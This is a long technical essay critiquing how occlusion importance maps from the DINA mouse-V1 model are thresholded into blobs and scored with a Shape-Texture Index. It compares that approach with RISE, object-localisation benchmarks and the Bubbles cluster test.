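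Another option is to average maps from several widths into one. The maps do contain different information. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* notes that its maps at different patch sizes are not simply averages of one another. However, if the feature change grows with σ², raw values from a window with σ = 8 are about 16 times as large as those from σ = 2, so the widest window dominates the average. Rescaling each map first prevents this, but it gives a nearly blank map as much influence as a clear one. Averaging also hides the most useful result, that a region matters at one width and not at another. In the example of the two identical patches, that difference would reveal the redundancy.

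### Random masks instead of a grid

A window that hides one place at a time can't detect most interactions, whatever its stride. Random masks hide many places at once and so test many combinations. *RISE* defines the importance of a pixel λ as the average class score over masks that leave it visible, and estimates it from N random masks:

S(λ) ≈ 1 / (N · E[M]) · Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

Here I ⊙ M_i is the image with each pixel multiplied by its mask value, and E[M] is the average mask value. For images 224 pixels wide, each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, both equally likely. Interpolation enlarges the grid to 256 pixels, and the mask is a 224-pixel section taken from a random position, so the cell boundaries fall in a different place each time.

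RISE does not distinguish between the two difficult cases in the table. Suppose each patch is visible half the time, independently of the other. If the feature is the larger value, its average is 1 when A is visible and 0.75 overall. If it is the smaller value, the averages are 0.5 and 0.25. In both cases, A scores 0.25 above a region that has no influence. RISE therefore finds redundant patches that a small sliding window would miss, but its map doesn't show whether the network needs both patches or just one.

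*RISE* compares its maps with those from a 64-pixel sliding window at a stride of 8. One test removes pixels in order of importance and averages the class probability over the removal steps, so a lower score is better. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and the sliding window 0.142. The reverse test adds pixels to a blurred image, so a higher score is better. RISE scored 0.727 and the sliding window 0.662. But RISE used 8,000 masks, while a window of that size and stride has only 441 positions within the image. The comparison also includes only one window size, so it doesn't show how much of RISE's advantage comes from testing combinations.

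Random sampling adds noise, which *RISE* reports as a problem especially when objects vary in size. In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) found that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave stable but coarse maps. Grids with more than 12 cells per side gave noisy maps unless more than 10,000 masks were used, and a single mask was less likely to hide a whole feature. Some settings also waste many runs. If each cell in a 3 by 3 grid has a 10% chance of being visible, about 39% of the masks hide the entire image.

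Sakowicz also found that without the random shifts, the grid leaves visible lines on the finished map, even when the masks are blurred. As an alternative to shifting, Sakowicz replaces the square cells with irregular polygons, made by scattering random points over the image and assigning each pixel to its nearest point. This pattern is called a Voronoi mesh. A Gaussian blur then softens the polygons' edges, and using many different meshes prevents any one pattern from showing on the map.

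Other variants use no mesh. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) places small square patches at random positions and gives them random strengths. Sakowicz describes GLAS, which places Gaussian windows on a grid. One version gradually removes the most important areas from the image and then searches for others, which helps when one prominent object would otherwise dominate the map.

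On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the polygons improved the pixel-removal score from 0.099 to 0.092, but the most important pixel lay inside a labelled object slightly less often (86.0% of images, against 87.3% for the square cells). A smaller test on 200 photographs suggests that mask shape matters most when the pieces are large. With 16 pieces per mask, a quarter of them visible, the polygons located the object more often (81.2% against 77.3%), but with 81 pieces the squares did better (90.3% against 87.3%).

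## Cutting the map into contiguous regions

Wang and colleagues next cut each importance map into contiguous regions. The number and size of the regions depend on the map, but also on the threshold, the rule for what counts as connected, and how the map was rescaled beforehand.

### Thresholding and labelling a small grid

The grid below is a small map after rescaling. Values above 0.6 are in bold.

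| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | **0.7** | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | **0.9** | **1.0** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.7** | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.8** | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Connected-component labelling sorts the eight bold pixels into groups:

1. Scan the grid row by row until you reach a bold pixel without a label, and give it a new label.
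2. Give the same label to its bold neighbours, then to their bold neighbours, and so on until there are none left.
3. Resume the scan.

If only pixels that share a side are neighbours (4-neighbour connection), the grid has three blobs. One has four pixels (B1, C1, B2 and C2), another has three (D3, D4 and E4), and the third is the single pixel G2. If pixels that touch at a corner are also neighbours (8-neighbour connection), C2 connects to D3 and the two larger blobs merge into one blob of seven pixels.

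Many analyses also delete tiny regions, which are often noise. Deleting single pixels here removes G2. The same grid therefore has three, two or one blobs, with a mean area from 2.7 to 7 pixels, depending on the two rules.

Lowering or raising the threshold can change the number of blobs. With 4-neighbour connection, lowering it to 0.4 adds C3 and D2, which merge the two larger blobs and leave two. Raising it to 0.75 also leaves two, because G2 disappears while the others only shrink.

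In their formulas, Wang and colleagues specify the threshold but not a neighbour rule or a minimum size. Software defaults for the neighbour rule differ, with SciPy's labelling function using 4-neighbour connection and scikit-image's using 8. The choice of rule probably matters little on DINA's maps, because they are smooth and two regions will rarely touch only at a corner. A minimum size could matter more, because a peak that barely exceeds 0.6 produces a region of a few pixels, which adds as much to the count as a large one and lowers the mean area.

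### DINA's six blobs per image

At a threshold of 0.6, Wang and colleagues found 6.21 ± 0.23 blobs per image, each with an area of 148.4 ± 29.5 pixels. Together the blobs cover about 920 of the image's 18,360 pixels, or 5%. A round blob of this size is 14 pixels across, or 14 degrees of the mouse's visual field.

Wang and colleagues describe both ranges as standard deviations, but the 0.23 for the number of blobs can't be the standard deviation across images, because whole numbers that average 6.21 have a standard deviation of at least 0.41. It is presumably the spread between the averages of the four mice. The number of blobs must vary more than that between single images, and the size of single blobs probably varies by more than 29.5 pixels.

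The close agreement between mice is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the four models could produce similar blob counts even if the animals' brains differed. The models share an architecture, an occluder and a threshold, and their test images come from the same collection.

Wang and colleagues infer from the small number of blobs that the feature map depends on a few separate places and that V1 encodes a scene through parallel, localised features. For both conclusions, they treat the number and size of the blobs as properties of the network.

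### How much of a blob's area comes from the method

DINA's point spread has a standard deviation s of 4.9 pixels for a squared measure and 5.7 for a linear one. If a single point's peak has a height h on the rescaled map, and the map is close to zero around it, the part above 0.6 is a disc with an area of

2πs² · ln(h / 0.6)

The table gives this area in pixels.

| Peak height | Squared measure | Linear measure |
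|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 77 | 103 |
| 0.9 | 61 | 82 |
| 0.8 | 43 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 31 |
| 0.65 | 12 | 16 |

These features are all single points, but their blobs differ in size because a higher peak is wider at the level of the cut. A blob's area therefore partly measures how important its region is relative to the strongest one in the image.

Even if only one window position in an image caused a feature change, the averaging step would spread it into a blob of about 51 pixels. The strongest blob in an image can therefore hardly be smaller than that unless the image border cuts part of it off.

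The reported mean of 148 pixels is larger than any value in the table, so DINA's blobs aren't all single points. They don't have to be extended features either, because a mixture of single points and merged pairs could average 148 pixels. Two equal points 14 pixels apart are too close to separate under the squared measure, and by the same formulas they form one blob of about 190 pixels.

The method has less control over the number of blobs. The map can separate peaks that are at least 15 to 18 pixels apart, so the image has room for more than 50 of them. A count of six is far below that limit, so something other than blur must keep it low. The threshold may be one cause, because it removes every peak below 0.6 of the range.

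### Why every map has a blob

Rescaling sets the highest pixel of each map to 1, which is above the 0.6 threshold, so every map that isn't constant has at least one blob. This includes maps from a network with random weights, whose features also change when part of the image does.

An almost flat map can also produce separate blobs. Suppose that hiding any part of an image changes the features by between 0.0100 and 0.0101. The network then depends almost evenly on the whole image, which is the alternative that Wang and colleagues reject. But rescaling would stretch this 1% difference to the full range from 0 to 1, and the threshold would then pick out separate blobs. Reporting the raw range of feature changes alongside the blob count would distinguish this case from real concentration.

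A single strong peak can also keep the others from being counted. Suppose a map has four well-separated peaks with a raw height of 0.05 on a background of zero. Rescaling gives each a height of 1, so the map has four blobs. Adding a fifth peak with a raw height of 0.10 lowers the original four to 0.5 after rescaling, and the count drops from four to one, even though the network depends on those four places as much as before. Under DINA's rule, a low count can therefore mean that few places matter or that one place matters more than twice as much as the rest.

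The lowest value affects the threshold in a similar way. If raw values run from 0.02 to 0.10, the threshold is 0.068, and a region that peaks at 0.062 falls below it. If one patch elsewhere has a value of 0, the threshold drops to 0.060, and the region becomes a blob. This is likely to happen in DINA, because local-mean fill produces zero feature change in perfectly uniform areas.

*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports this problem in maps of class evidence, where exceptionally low values raise the rescaled values of all other pixels, including the background. Dividing by the maximum without subtracting the minimum avoided the problem in those maps because their negative values count as background. Distances between feature maps are rarely negative, so on a map like DINA's the same division would keep any constant background and could push much of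 the image above 0.6.

### Percentiles, shares and Otsu's method

The example with five peaks also shows how other rules behave. The table assumes DINA's image size and the point spread for a squared measure, with one peak of height 1 and four of height 0.5.

| Rule | Level of the cut | Blobs | Area of strong blob | Area of each weak blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 of the range | 0.60 | 1 | 77 | – |
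| Half of the total importance | 0.30 | 5 | 182 | 77 |
| Otsu's method | 0.19 | 5 | 250 | 146 |
| Top 5% of pixels | 0.17 | 5 | 267 | 163 |

With one unchanged map, the strong blob's area varies by a factor of three and a half.

A percentile cut keeps a fixed share of the pixels, so one extreme value can't move the threshold much. Its drawback is that the total area kept is the same for every map. DINA's figure of 5% is a result, but a cut at the top 5% would fix it in advance, and the mean blob area would be 918 pixels divided by the number of blobs. Even a map that is flat apart from tiny irregularities would have 5% of its pixels above the cut.

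Wiggins, Firth and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Conformational Landscape of DNA Minicircles Through Atomic Force Microscopy*, used a percentile to align occlusion maps. They trained a network to recognise the shapes of tiny DNA loops, such as circles, rods and figure-eights, and made the maps with a 24 by 24 patch. They wanted to average the maps of up to 30 images per shape, but the molecules lay in different positions. They therefore took the top 5% of each map's values, found their weighted centre, and shifted the map to put this point in the middle. A percentile suits this purpose better because only the position of the pixels matters, not their total area. But if the highest values lie at both ends of a rod, their centre falls between them, where importance may be low. Labelling connected components first would reveal such cases.

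One can also set the threshold as a fraction of a percentile instead of the maximum. *LID 2020* (2020) describes a team from Seoul National University that did this in a challenge on learning from imperfect labels. The team argued that the maximum is an unstable reference and is partly why the detected region covers only a small part of the object. In the five-peak map, the 99th percentile is 0.45, so a threshold at 0.6 of that value is 0.27 and keeps all five peaks.

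Cutting at a fixed share of the total importance, such as half, keeps the smallest set of pixels that adds up to that share. This set is larger when importance is more spread out, so its area is informative. However, the total includes the background. If a low patch sets the minimum and the rest of the background lies at 0.1 after rescaling, the background adds up to about four times as much as all five peaks, and a cut at half the total would keep several thousand background pixels.

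Otsu's method chooses a threshold that separates high values from low ones. For every possible threshold, it splits the pixels into two groups and adds the variances within them, each weighted by the group's size. It picks the threshold with the lowest sum. This works well if the values form two clear clusters, such as ink and paper. An importance map whose values rise and fall smoothly has no gap between high and low values, but Otsu's method still returns a threshold, so getting one is not evidence that a natural division exists.

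### Lessons from object localisation

Researchers can't check the threshold against the true regions for most importance maps, because nobody knows where those regions are. Object localisation is an exception. Researchers train a classifier on image labels alone, compute a map of the evidence for a class, cut it at a threshold, and draw a box around the resulting region. They can then compare the box with one a person has drawn.

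*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) examines six methods of this kind, starting with class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The original CAM paper set the threshold at 0.2 of the map's maximum. The later CutMix paper used 0.15, and papers on other methods searched for a good value or didn't state one. The best threshold differed widely between datasets and network architectures.

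Papers after CAM reported better and better boxes, but these gains disappeared when the 2020 study compared the methods using each one's best threshold, the same data and the same amount of tuning. CAM averaged 64.5, and the five later methods scored between 0.5 and 3.7 points lower. Several differences in the older experiments contributed to the apparent gains, but the study shows that a method that only spreads its scores more widely can look better at a fixed threshold without improving the map. Similarly, if two networks yield different blob counts at a threshold of 0.6, the difference may come from how their importance values are distributed rather than how many places they use.

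The study also includes a baseline that uses no network and places a round Gaussian in the middle of every picture. It scored 48.9 on ImageNet, against 62.4 for CAM. Much of the agreement between a region and an object can therefore come from photographers' tendency to centre their subject.

The choice of region also matters. The older measure used a box around only the largest connected component, on the assumption that the object is usually large. The revised version uses boxes around every component and takes the best match.

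In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) object that picking the best threshold on the test images requires bounding boxes that real users don't have. They found that Otsu's method, which needs no boxes, gave low accuracy, which they attribute to the method ignoring context within the image. They instead generate approximate boxes automatically for a separate set of images and choose the threshold that fits those boxes.

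Murtaza and colleagues' results show how much the threshold can matter. For CAM on a collection of bird photographs, they chose the network using boxes from an older algorithm called Selective Search, which match human ones poorly. With a threshold fitted to the test images, 61.2% of the predicted boxes were correct, but with one fitted to the Selective Search boxes, only 22.8% were. When they instead generated the boxes with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, the figures were 69.8% and 68.0%.

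No single threshold suits every image. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares thresholds on radar images. In one example, a threshold at 45% of the maximum gave a good box, while 30% included too much background and higher thresholds covered only part of the object. The best of three thresholds differed among the several images tested.

A researcher without reference boxes can still report results at many thresholds. *Region-CAM* (2025) averages localisation accuracy over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For blobs, a curve of the count against the threshold would be more useful than an average. In the five-peak map, the count jumps from one to five as the threshold passes 0.5, which reveals the four hidden peaks. If DINA's count stayed near six between thresholds of, for example, 0.4 and 0.8, we could learn much more about the maps from that figure.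 Wang and colleagues report the count only at a threshold of 0.6.

### Detecting blobs by their shape

Some detectors identify regions by the shape of a peak instead of a fixed height. The classic version blurs the map with Gaussians of many widths and selects the width that gives the strongest response at each peak. The reported size then doesn't depend on the peak's height. For DINA's point spread with a squared measure, the width would be 4.9 pixels whether the height was 1 or 0.7.

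Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025), in *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, rejected this detector because it finds only symmetric blobs in a limited range of sizes and often reports the same blob several times. They wanted to know whether networks that trace blood vessels in 3D scans use the wider structure of the vessel tree or only the immediate surroundings. They trained U-Nets, a standard architecture for outlining structures, on scans of liver and brain vessels. They picked points at vessel branches, endings and midpoints and computed the gradient of the network's output at each point with respect to every voxel (3D pixel) of the input.

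To find blobs in these gradient maps, they used the Frangi filter:

1. Blur the map with Gaussians with standard deviations from 2 to 16 voxels.
2. At each voxel and each scale, measure how sharply the values curve in three perpendicular directions. A bright tube curves strongly across its width and hardly at all along its length, while a ball curves equally in every direction.
3. Combine the three curvatures into a score.
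4. Cut the scores with Otsu's method and delete small components.

The filter was originally designed to enhance vessels, and its formula, as printed, favours tubes over the compact blobs that Garret and colleagues were looking for. One factor in the score is exp(−R²/2β²), where R is the smallest curvature divided by the geometric mean of the other two, and β is 0.5. This factor is 1 for a perfect tube (R = 0) and 0.14 for a perfect ball (R = 1). A lone ball can still pass, because Otsu's method sets the threshold relative to the scores in the same map. They chose the filter's settings by eye, since no reference blobs exist, and acknowledge that the choice of threshold and minimum size affects the result.

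A compact region of positive gradient appeared near the chosen point in 99.7% of 2,612 liver maps and 94.6% of 8,529 brain maps. The average number of blobs per map was close to one in both datasets. The table gives the other results.

| Measure | Liver vessels | Brain vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient size inside the blob, relative to outside | 109 ± 53.5 | 356 ± 199 |
| Fisher contrast | 0.777 ± 0.349 | 1.45 ± 0.708 |
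| Median distance from blob centre to chosen point, in voxels | 0.64 | 0.20 |

Any cut that selects high values makes the inside higher than the outside, so the ratios of 109 and 356 are less impressive than they look. On a DINA map with only one point feature, a cut at 0.6 gives a ratio of about 160 because most of the map is empty.

Fisher contrast is the squared difference between the means inside and outside the blob, divided by the sum of the two variances. A value of 0.777 means the two means differ by only about 0.9 of their combined standard deviation. The gradients must therefore vary widely from voxel to voxel, most likely inside the blob.

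The distances are better evidence, because the detector doesn't use the position of the chosen point. They show that the output at a point depends most on the input at almost the same place. Garret and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on local cues and make little use of the vessel tree. However, a convolutional network's units tend to respond most to the centre of their receptive field whatever the image contains, as Luo and colleagues' analysis predicts. Garret and colleagues analysed only points the network had correctly labelled as vessel, and they note that background points would show whether it responds to vessels or just to the queried location. If background points produced the same blobs, the blobs would be weak evidence of how the network recognises vessels.

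### The cluster test from psychology

None of these rules estimates how large a region would appear by chance. Psychologists who use a technique called Bubbles have a test for this. Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced Bubbles in 2001 to find out which parts of a picture people use to recognise it. Bubbles also uses Gaussian windows, but to reveal parts of the picture instead of hiding them.

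In *Abnormal visual representations associated with confusion of perceived facial expression in schizophrenia*, Faghel-Soubeyrand, Lecomte and colleagues (2020) used Bubbles to compare 16 people who had both schizophrenia and social anxiety disorder with 14 controls. Participants saw faces through randomly placed Gaussian holes and had to identify the expression as joy, fear, anger or neutral. The researchers split each picture into five layers, from coarse to fine detail, and placed the holes in each layer separately. They adjusted the number of holes to keep each person at 75% correct. On average, patients needed 130 holes and controls needed 90.

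Each participant completed 1,000 trials. For every pixel, a regression estimated how strongly a hole there correlated with correct answers. The researchers summed the resulting maps within each group, smoothed them with a Gaussian, and converted them to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each value is from the average expected by chance.

In a map of 65,536 pixels, some z-scores will be high by chance. Smoothing makes the scores of neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, so chance also produces whole regions of high scores. Alan Chauvin, Keith Worsley and colleagues published a test for such maps in 2005. It keeps the pixels above a chosen z-score and discards every connected region small enough to have arisen by chance. Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues used a z-score of 2.7 and a minimum region size of 277 pixels.

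The standard theory of smooth random maps shows where such a minimum comes from. For a map of A pixels that contains only noise, smoothed with a standard deviation of b pixels:

1. The share of pixels above 2.7 is 0.35%, or 227 of 65,536.
2. The expected number of separate regions above a z-score of z is about A / (2b²) · (2π)^(−3/2) · z · e^(−z²/2). With b = 15, this is 0.65.
3. The average region therefore has 227 / 0.65, or about 350 pixels.
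4. Region sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the expected number of regions larger than k pixels is 0.65 · e^(−k/350). This falls to 0.05 at about 890 pixels.

The study gives the smoothing as a standard deviation of 15 pixels, but its minimum region size of 277 looks much too low for that amount of smoothing. By this calculation, noise alone would produce a region of that size in about a quarter of maps. A minimum of about 270 would be right if 15 pixels were the Gaussian's full width at half its height, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.4 pixels. The two measures of width may therefore have been confused.

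The minimum also depends strongly on smoothing. In *Features and Extra-Striate Body Area Representations of Diagnostic Body Parts*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2022) applied the same test to pictures of angry, fearful and neutral body postures, again with a threshold of 2.7 but with a standard deviation of 8 pixels. At that width, the average chance region has about 100 pixels. They found that people relied mainly on the torso and arms.

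The z-score threshold is a free choice, and Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues call theirs arbitrary. A low threshold favours broad, weak regions, and a high one favours small, strong ones. The test applies to a region as a whole, so it doesn't show that every pixel in the region matters.

A region that fails the test isn't necessarily unimportant. In the 2020 study, the controls' map had significant regions at the mouth and eyes, while the patients' map had them only at the mouth. The researchers conclude that patients never relied on the eyes, but the patients' use of the eyes could have been just below the cutoff and the controls' just above it. Comparing the two groups directly at the eyes would be stronger evidence. The researchers made such a comparison for coarse and fine detail and found that patients relied less on the finest layer. A cutoff causes the same problem in DINA, where the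 blob count leaves out a region with an importance of 0.59 but includes one with 0.61.

The cluster test doesn't transfer directly to DINA's maps. In Bubbles, the noise comes from the random positions of the holes and the variability of people's answers, and the test is based on what the map would look like if the answers were unrelated to the positions. An occlusion map of a deterministic network has no such noise. A minimum blob size for DINA would therefore have to come from null maps, such as those of networks with random weights.

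## Describing what the regions contain

After labelling, a blob is only a list of pixels. To compare blobs, researchers reduce each list to a few numbers that describe the blob's position, size, elongation, mean importance and image content. Wang and colleagues focused on content, scoring every blob on a scale from texture to shape. They concluded from the scores that activity in mouse V1 carries information about texture.

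### Position, elongation and importance

scikit-image, a Python library for image analysis, computes most of these measurements. A blob's position is its centroid, the average row and column of its pixels, with or without weighting by importance. For elongation, the library finds the ellipse with the same spread of pixels and reports its long and short axes. Solidity is the blob's area divided by the area of the smallest outline without dents that encloses it.

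The table gives these measurements for two blobs calculated from DINA's point spread with a squared measure. One blob comes from a single important point, and the other comes from two equally important points 14 pixels apart, which the map merges into one.

| Measurement | Single point | Two merged points |
|---|---|---|
| Area in pixels | 77 | 190 |
| Long and short axes in pixels | 10 and 10 | 27 and 10 |
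| Solidity | 1 | 0.88 |
| Mean importance | 0.78 | 0.78 |

An elongated blob therefore may not correspond to an elongated object. The centroid of the merged blob lies midway between the two points, where the picture may show nothing of interest. A solidity well below 1 is a sign that a blob may be a merger.

Mean importance adds less information than it seems to, because it tends to rise with the blob's area. For a single point with a peak of height h, the mean inside the blob is (h − 0.6) / ln(h / 0.6). As the peak falls from 1 to 0.7, the mean falls from 0.78 to 0.65 and the area falls from 77 pixels to 23. This relationship alone can produce a correlation between area and mean importance, so the correlation isn't a finding about the network.

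### The Shape–Texture Index

Wang and colleagues describe the content of a blob with a score they call the Shape–Texture Index, or STI. They compute it from the edges inside the blob:

1. Find edges with the Sobel operator, a pair of 3 by 3 kernels that measure how steeply brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom.
2. Keep the pixels where the change is strong, and thin each band of them to a line one pixel wide, called a skeleton.
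3. For each connected segment of the skeleton, compute the angle θ of the straight line from one endpoint to the other.
4. Treat each angle as an arrow of length 1, average the N arrows, and take the length of the result. This is the orientation coherence, R = |(1/N) Σ e^(iθ)|.
5. Divide each segment's path length by the straight-line distance between its endpoints, and average over the segments. This is the tortuosity, T.
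6. Convert tortuosity to a texture strength, 1 − exp(−α(T − 1)), and subtract it from R.

Positive scores are supposed to indicate shape and negative scores texture. The formulas require only that α be positive. This α is different from the occluder strength, which has the same symbol. The examples below assume α = 1.

Suppose a blob has three nearly straight, nearly parallel edges at 40°, 45° and 50°, with a tortuosity of 1.05. Its coherence is 0.997 and its texture strength is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 0.049, so its STI is 0.95. A second blob has four tangled edges at 10°, 80°, −160° and −60°, with a tortuosity of 1.8. The edge directions nearly cancel, so its coherence is 0.18. Its texture strength is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 0.55, and its STI is −0.37.

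The choice of α makes a large difference to the tangled blob:

| α | Parallel edges | Tangled edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 0.78 | −0.80 |

In all four mice, Wang and colleagues found scores centred near zero with a broad spread. They conclude that the blobs include shape-dominated, texture-dominated and mixed regions, and that mixed ones are the most common. They note that neuroscientists usually attribute texture sensitivity to the second visual area, V2, and take the texture-dominated blobs as a sign that V1 also carries texture information.

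The centre of the distribution is hard to interpret without the value of α, since a larger α would move every blob with winding edges towards texture. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from straight edges in many directions or from winding edges that run side by side. Even a simple closed outline, such as a square or a circle, scores about 0, so the index would class it as mixed although it is a clear shape. If the software splits a square at its corners and traces the sides in turn, the four arrows cancel and the tortuosity is 1. If it treats a circle as one long segment that ends next to where it began, the coherence is 1 but the texture strength is also close to 1.

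### Problems with the formulas

An edge has an orientation but no direction, because a line at 0° is also a line at 180°. The coherence formula doesn't account for this. If the software traces two parallel edges in opposite directions, their direction vectors cancel and R is 0, as if the edges were completely disordered. The standard remedy is to double the angles before averaging. The two edges then have angles of 0° and 360°, and R is 1. Perpendicular edges, which have a coherence of 0.71 under the printed formula, correctly get 0.

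Always tracing from the upper endpoint wouldn't solve the problem, because nearly parallel edges could still count as disordered if they are close to horizontal, like those along a horizon. Two such edges, one sloping down 5° to the right and the other 5° to the left, would have angles of 5° and 175° and a coherence of 0.09. Two nearly vertical edges that also differ by 10°, such as a pair of tree trunks, would have a coherence of 0.996.

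Coherence also depends on the number of segments. A single segment always has a coherence of 1. For more segments, the value expected by chance follows from the theory of random walks. Borwein, Nuyens and colleagues (2010) study the expected distance from the starting point after n steps of length 1 in random directions, and dividing this distance by n gives the expected coherence. For two segments, only the angle φ between them matters, so one can hold the first step fixed, as *Short walk adventures* (2018) does in its formula for the general case. The coherence is then |1 + e^(iφ)| / 2, or |cos(φ/2)|, which averages 2/π over all angles.

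| Randomly oriented segments | Expected coherence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.28 |

Four straight edges in random directions therefore score 0.45 on average, well into the range for shape. With α = 1, they would need a tortuosity of 1.6 to bring the average down to zero. DINA's blobs are about 14 pixels across and have room for only a few segments, so this bias probably affects many of them. Having so few segments also makes the scores vary more, since the coherence of four random segments has a standard deviation of 0.22. A fairer measure is (NR² − 1) / (N − 1), where R must still be computed from doubled angles. It averages zero for random directions with two or more segments.

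A straight line should have a tortuosity of 1, but Wang and colleagues' measure can give other values because they define a segment's length as its number of pixels. A horizontal line of 10 pixels spans a distance of 9, so its tortuosity is 10/9, or 1.11. A diagonal line of 10 pixels spans 9√2, or 12.7, so its tortuosity is 0.79, even though no path can be shorter than the straight line between its ends. With α = 1, the horizontal line has an STI of 0.89 and the diagonal one has 1.24, which is outside the index's stated range of −1 to 1.

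Counting pixels distorts tortuosity most for short segments. A straight horizontal line of 3 pixels has a tortuosity of 1.5, so an edge that breaks into small pieces looks like texture even if all the pieces are straight and aligned. Adding up the steps along the path, with 1 for a step to the side and √2 for a diagonal step, gives horizontal and diagonal lines the correct value of 1. Lines at angles in between can still come out up to 8% too long. The software may already measure length this way, or trace edges differently from the printed formulas, so the size of these errors in the published scores is uncertain.

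Cutting contours at a blob's border also makes them look straighter. Half a circle with a radius of 20 pixels has a tortuosity of 1.57, but any 14-pixel stretch of it has a tortuosity of only 1.02. A small blob on the outline of a round object will therefore contain an edge that looks straight. That edge's score depends on the size of the blob, which depends on the threshold and the height of the peak.

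### What a blob contains and what the network uses

Even a perfect index would describe only the image inside a blob, and the network may respond to a different property of that image than the one the index measures. For example, if a leafy branch crosses a bright sky, the Sobel operator finds the edges of many small leaves, so the blob scores as texture. The network might respond only to the branch as a broad dark band and produce the same features if the leaves were blurred together.

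This is a real possibility for DINA. The Sobel operator measures changes over 3 pixels, close to the finest detail in the image, whereas the match with neural activity seems to depend mostly on coarse structure. An average blob also covers only about eight cells of the feature map. Eight numbers can reflect how much contrast an area contains, but they are too few to record much about where individual edges run.

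*Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* (Bolaños, Orlandi and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on texture in mouse V1 because the experiment controlled the pictures. The researchers generated pictures of four kinds of texture (scales, rocks, honeycomb and plants). For each picture they made a "scramble" with the same average brightness, contrast, average spatial frequency and mix of orientations, but without the more complex statistical structure that makes a texture recognisable. A difference in response between a picture and its scramble therefore can't come from contrast alone.

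They recorded from V1 and from LM, an area they consider the mouse's equivalent of V2. The measure d′ is the difference between the average responses to textures and scrambles, relative to the spread of the responses.

| | V1 | LM |
|---|---|---|
| d′, activity averaged over the area | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| d′, average of single neurons | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a classifier using many neurons (chance is 50%) | 77% | 81% |

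So V1 carries information about texture, though less than LM. Averaging d′ across single neurons can understate how much. For scales, the average d′ in V1 was only 0.02, but the classifier distinguished scales from their scrambles 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues' conclusion about V1 is therefore probably right, but the STI adds little support for it.

Texture also has different meanings in the two studies. An ideal honeycomb consists of straight edges in three directions, so its STI, calculated with enough segments and doubled angles, is about 0, or mixed. Corduroy is ordinarily considered a texture, but its parallel ridges would score as shape. A scramble of tangled noise could get a strongly negative score, even though Bolaños and colleagues designed scrambles specifically to lack the structure of a texture.

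### Controls for the content of blobs

The simplest control is to compute the same index on random windows. For each blob, one would move its outline to, say, 100 random places in the same picture, away from the other blobs, and keep the places where the brightness varies about as much as it does inside the blob. Without this matching, any difference between the blobs and the random windows might only reflect the bias of local-mean fill towards edges and texture.

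If the blobs and the windows had the same distribution of scores, the broad spread around zero would reflect the photographs and the index, and would not be evidence about the network's preferences. If the blobs scored higher, the network would appear to favour places with straight, aligned edges. Errors in the formulas matter less in this comparison because they affect both sets about equally. Wang and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

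However, random windows differ from blobs in position, which could affect the comparison. Photographs often have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, and Bolaños and colleagues found that V1 distinguished textures from scrambles better in the upper visual field. A second set of control windows could apply each blob's outline, at the same position, to a different photograph. This would match position and size exactly, but contrast would need to be matched again.

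Neither set of windows can show which property of a blob's content the network responds to, because that requires changing the content. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes a suitable way to make replacement content. A program measures the statistics of a photograph, then adjusts random noise until it has the same statistics. Matching only the spectrum, which describes how much contrast the picture has at each scale and orientation, produces structured noise. Also matching further statistics, such as how often different kinds of edges occur together, produces a picture that often looks much like the original texture, but with its details in new places.

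One could put each kind of replacement inside a blob and measure the feature change:

- If the synthetic texture changes the features little and the noise changes them a lot, the network relies on texture.
- If both change them a lot, the exact arrangement of the contours probably matters, which is closer to what "shape" usually means.
- If neither does, the spectrum is enough, and the distinction between shape and texture is irrelevant to the network in that place.

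An edge-preserving blur would test the opposite case by removing fine texture while keeping the main contours. All these edits need a soft border for the same reason the occluder does. The synthetic ones also need several random versions of each patch.

The main difficulty is that the blobs are small. An average DINA blob has only 148 pixels, while the full set of texture statistics that Bolaños and colleagues used to analyse their pictures has 740 numbers. Matching that many statistics within a blob would come close to copying it. The program would have to use a smaller set, or measure the statistics over a larger area of similar texture around the blob, where one exists.

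### Blobs, images and mice

DINA's analysis includes about 7,000 blobs, from 280 test images for each of four mice and an average of 6.21 blobs per image. These blobs aren't independent observations, because blobs from one image share a scene and a rescaled map, and all the blobs from one mouse come from the same trained network.

The order of averaging can change the sign of the result. Suppose one image has a single blob with an STI of 0.6, and another has nine blobs with an STI of −0.2 each. The average over all ten blobs is −0.12, but averaging within each image first and then across the two images gives 0.2. Averaging over blobs gives more weight to images with many of them, and the number of blobs depends on the threshold.

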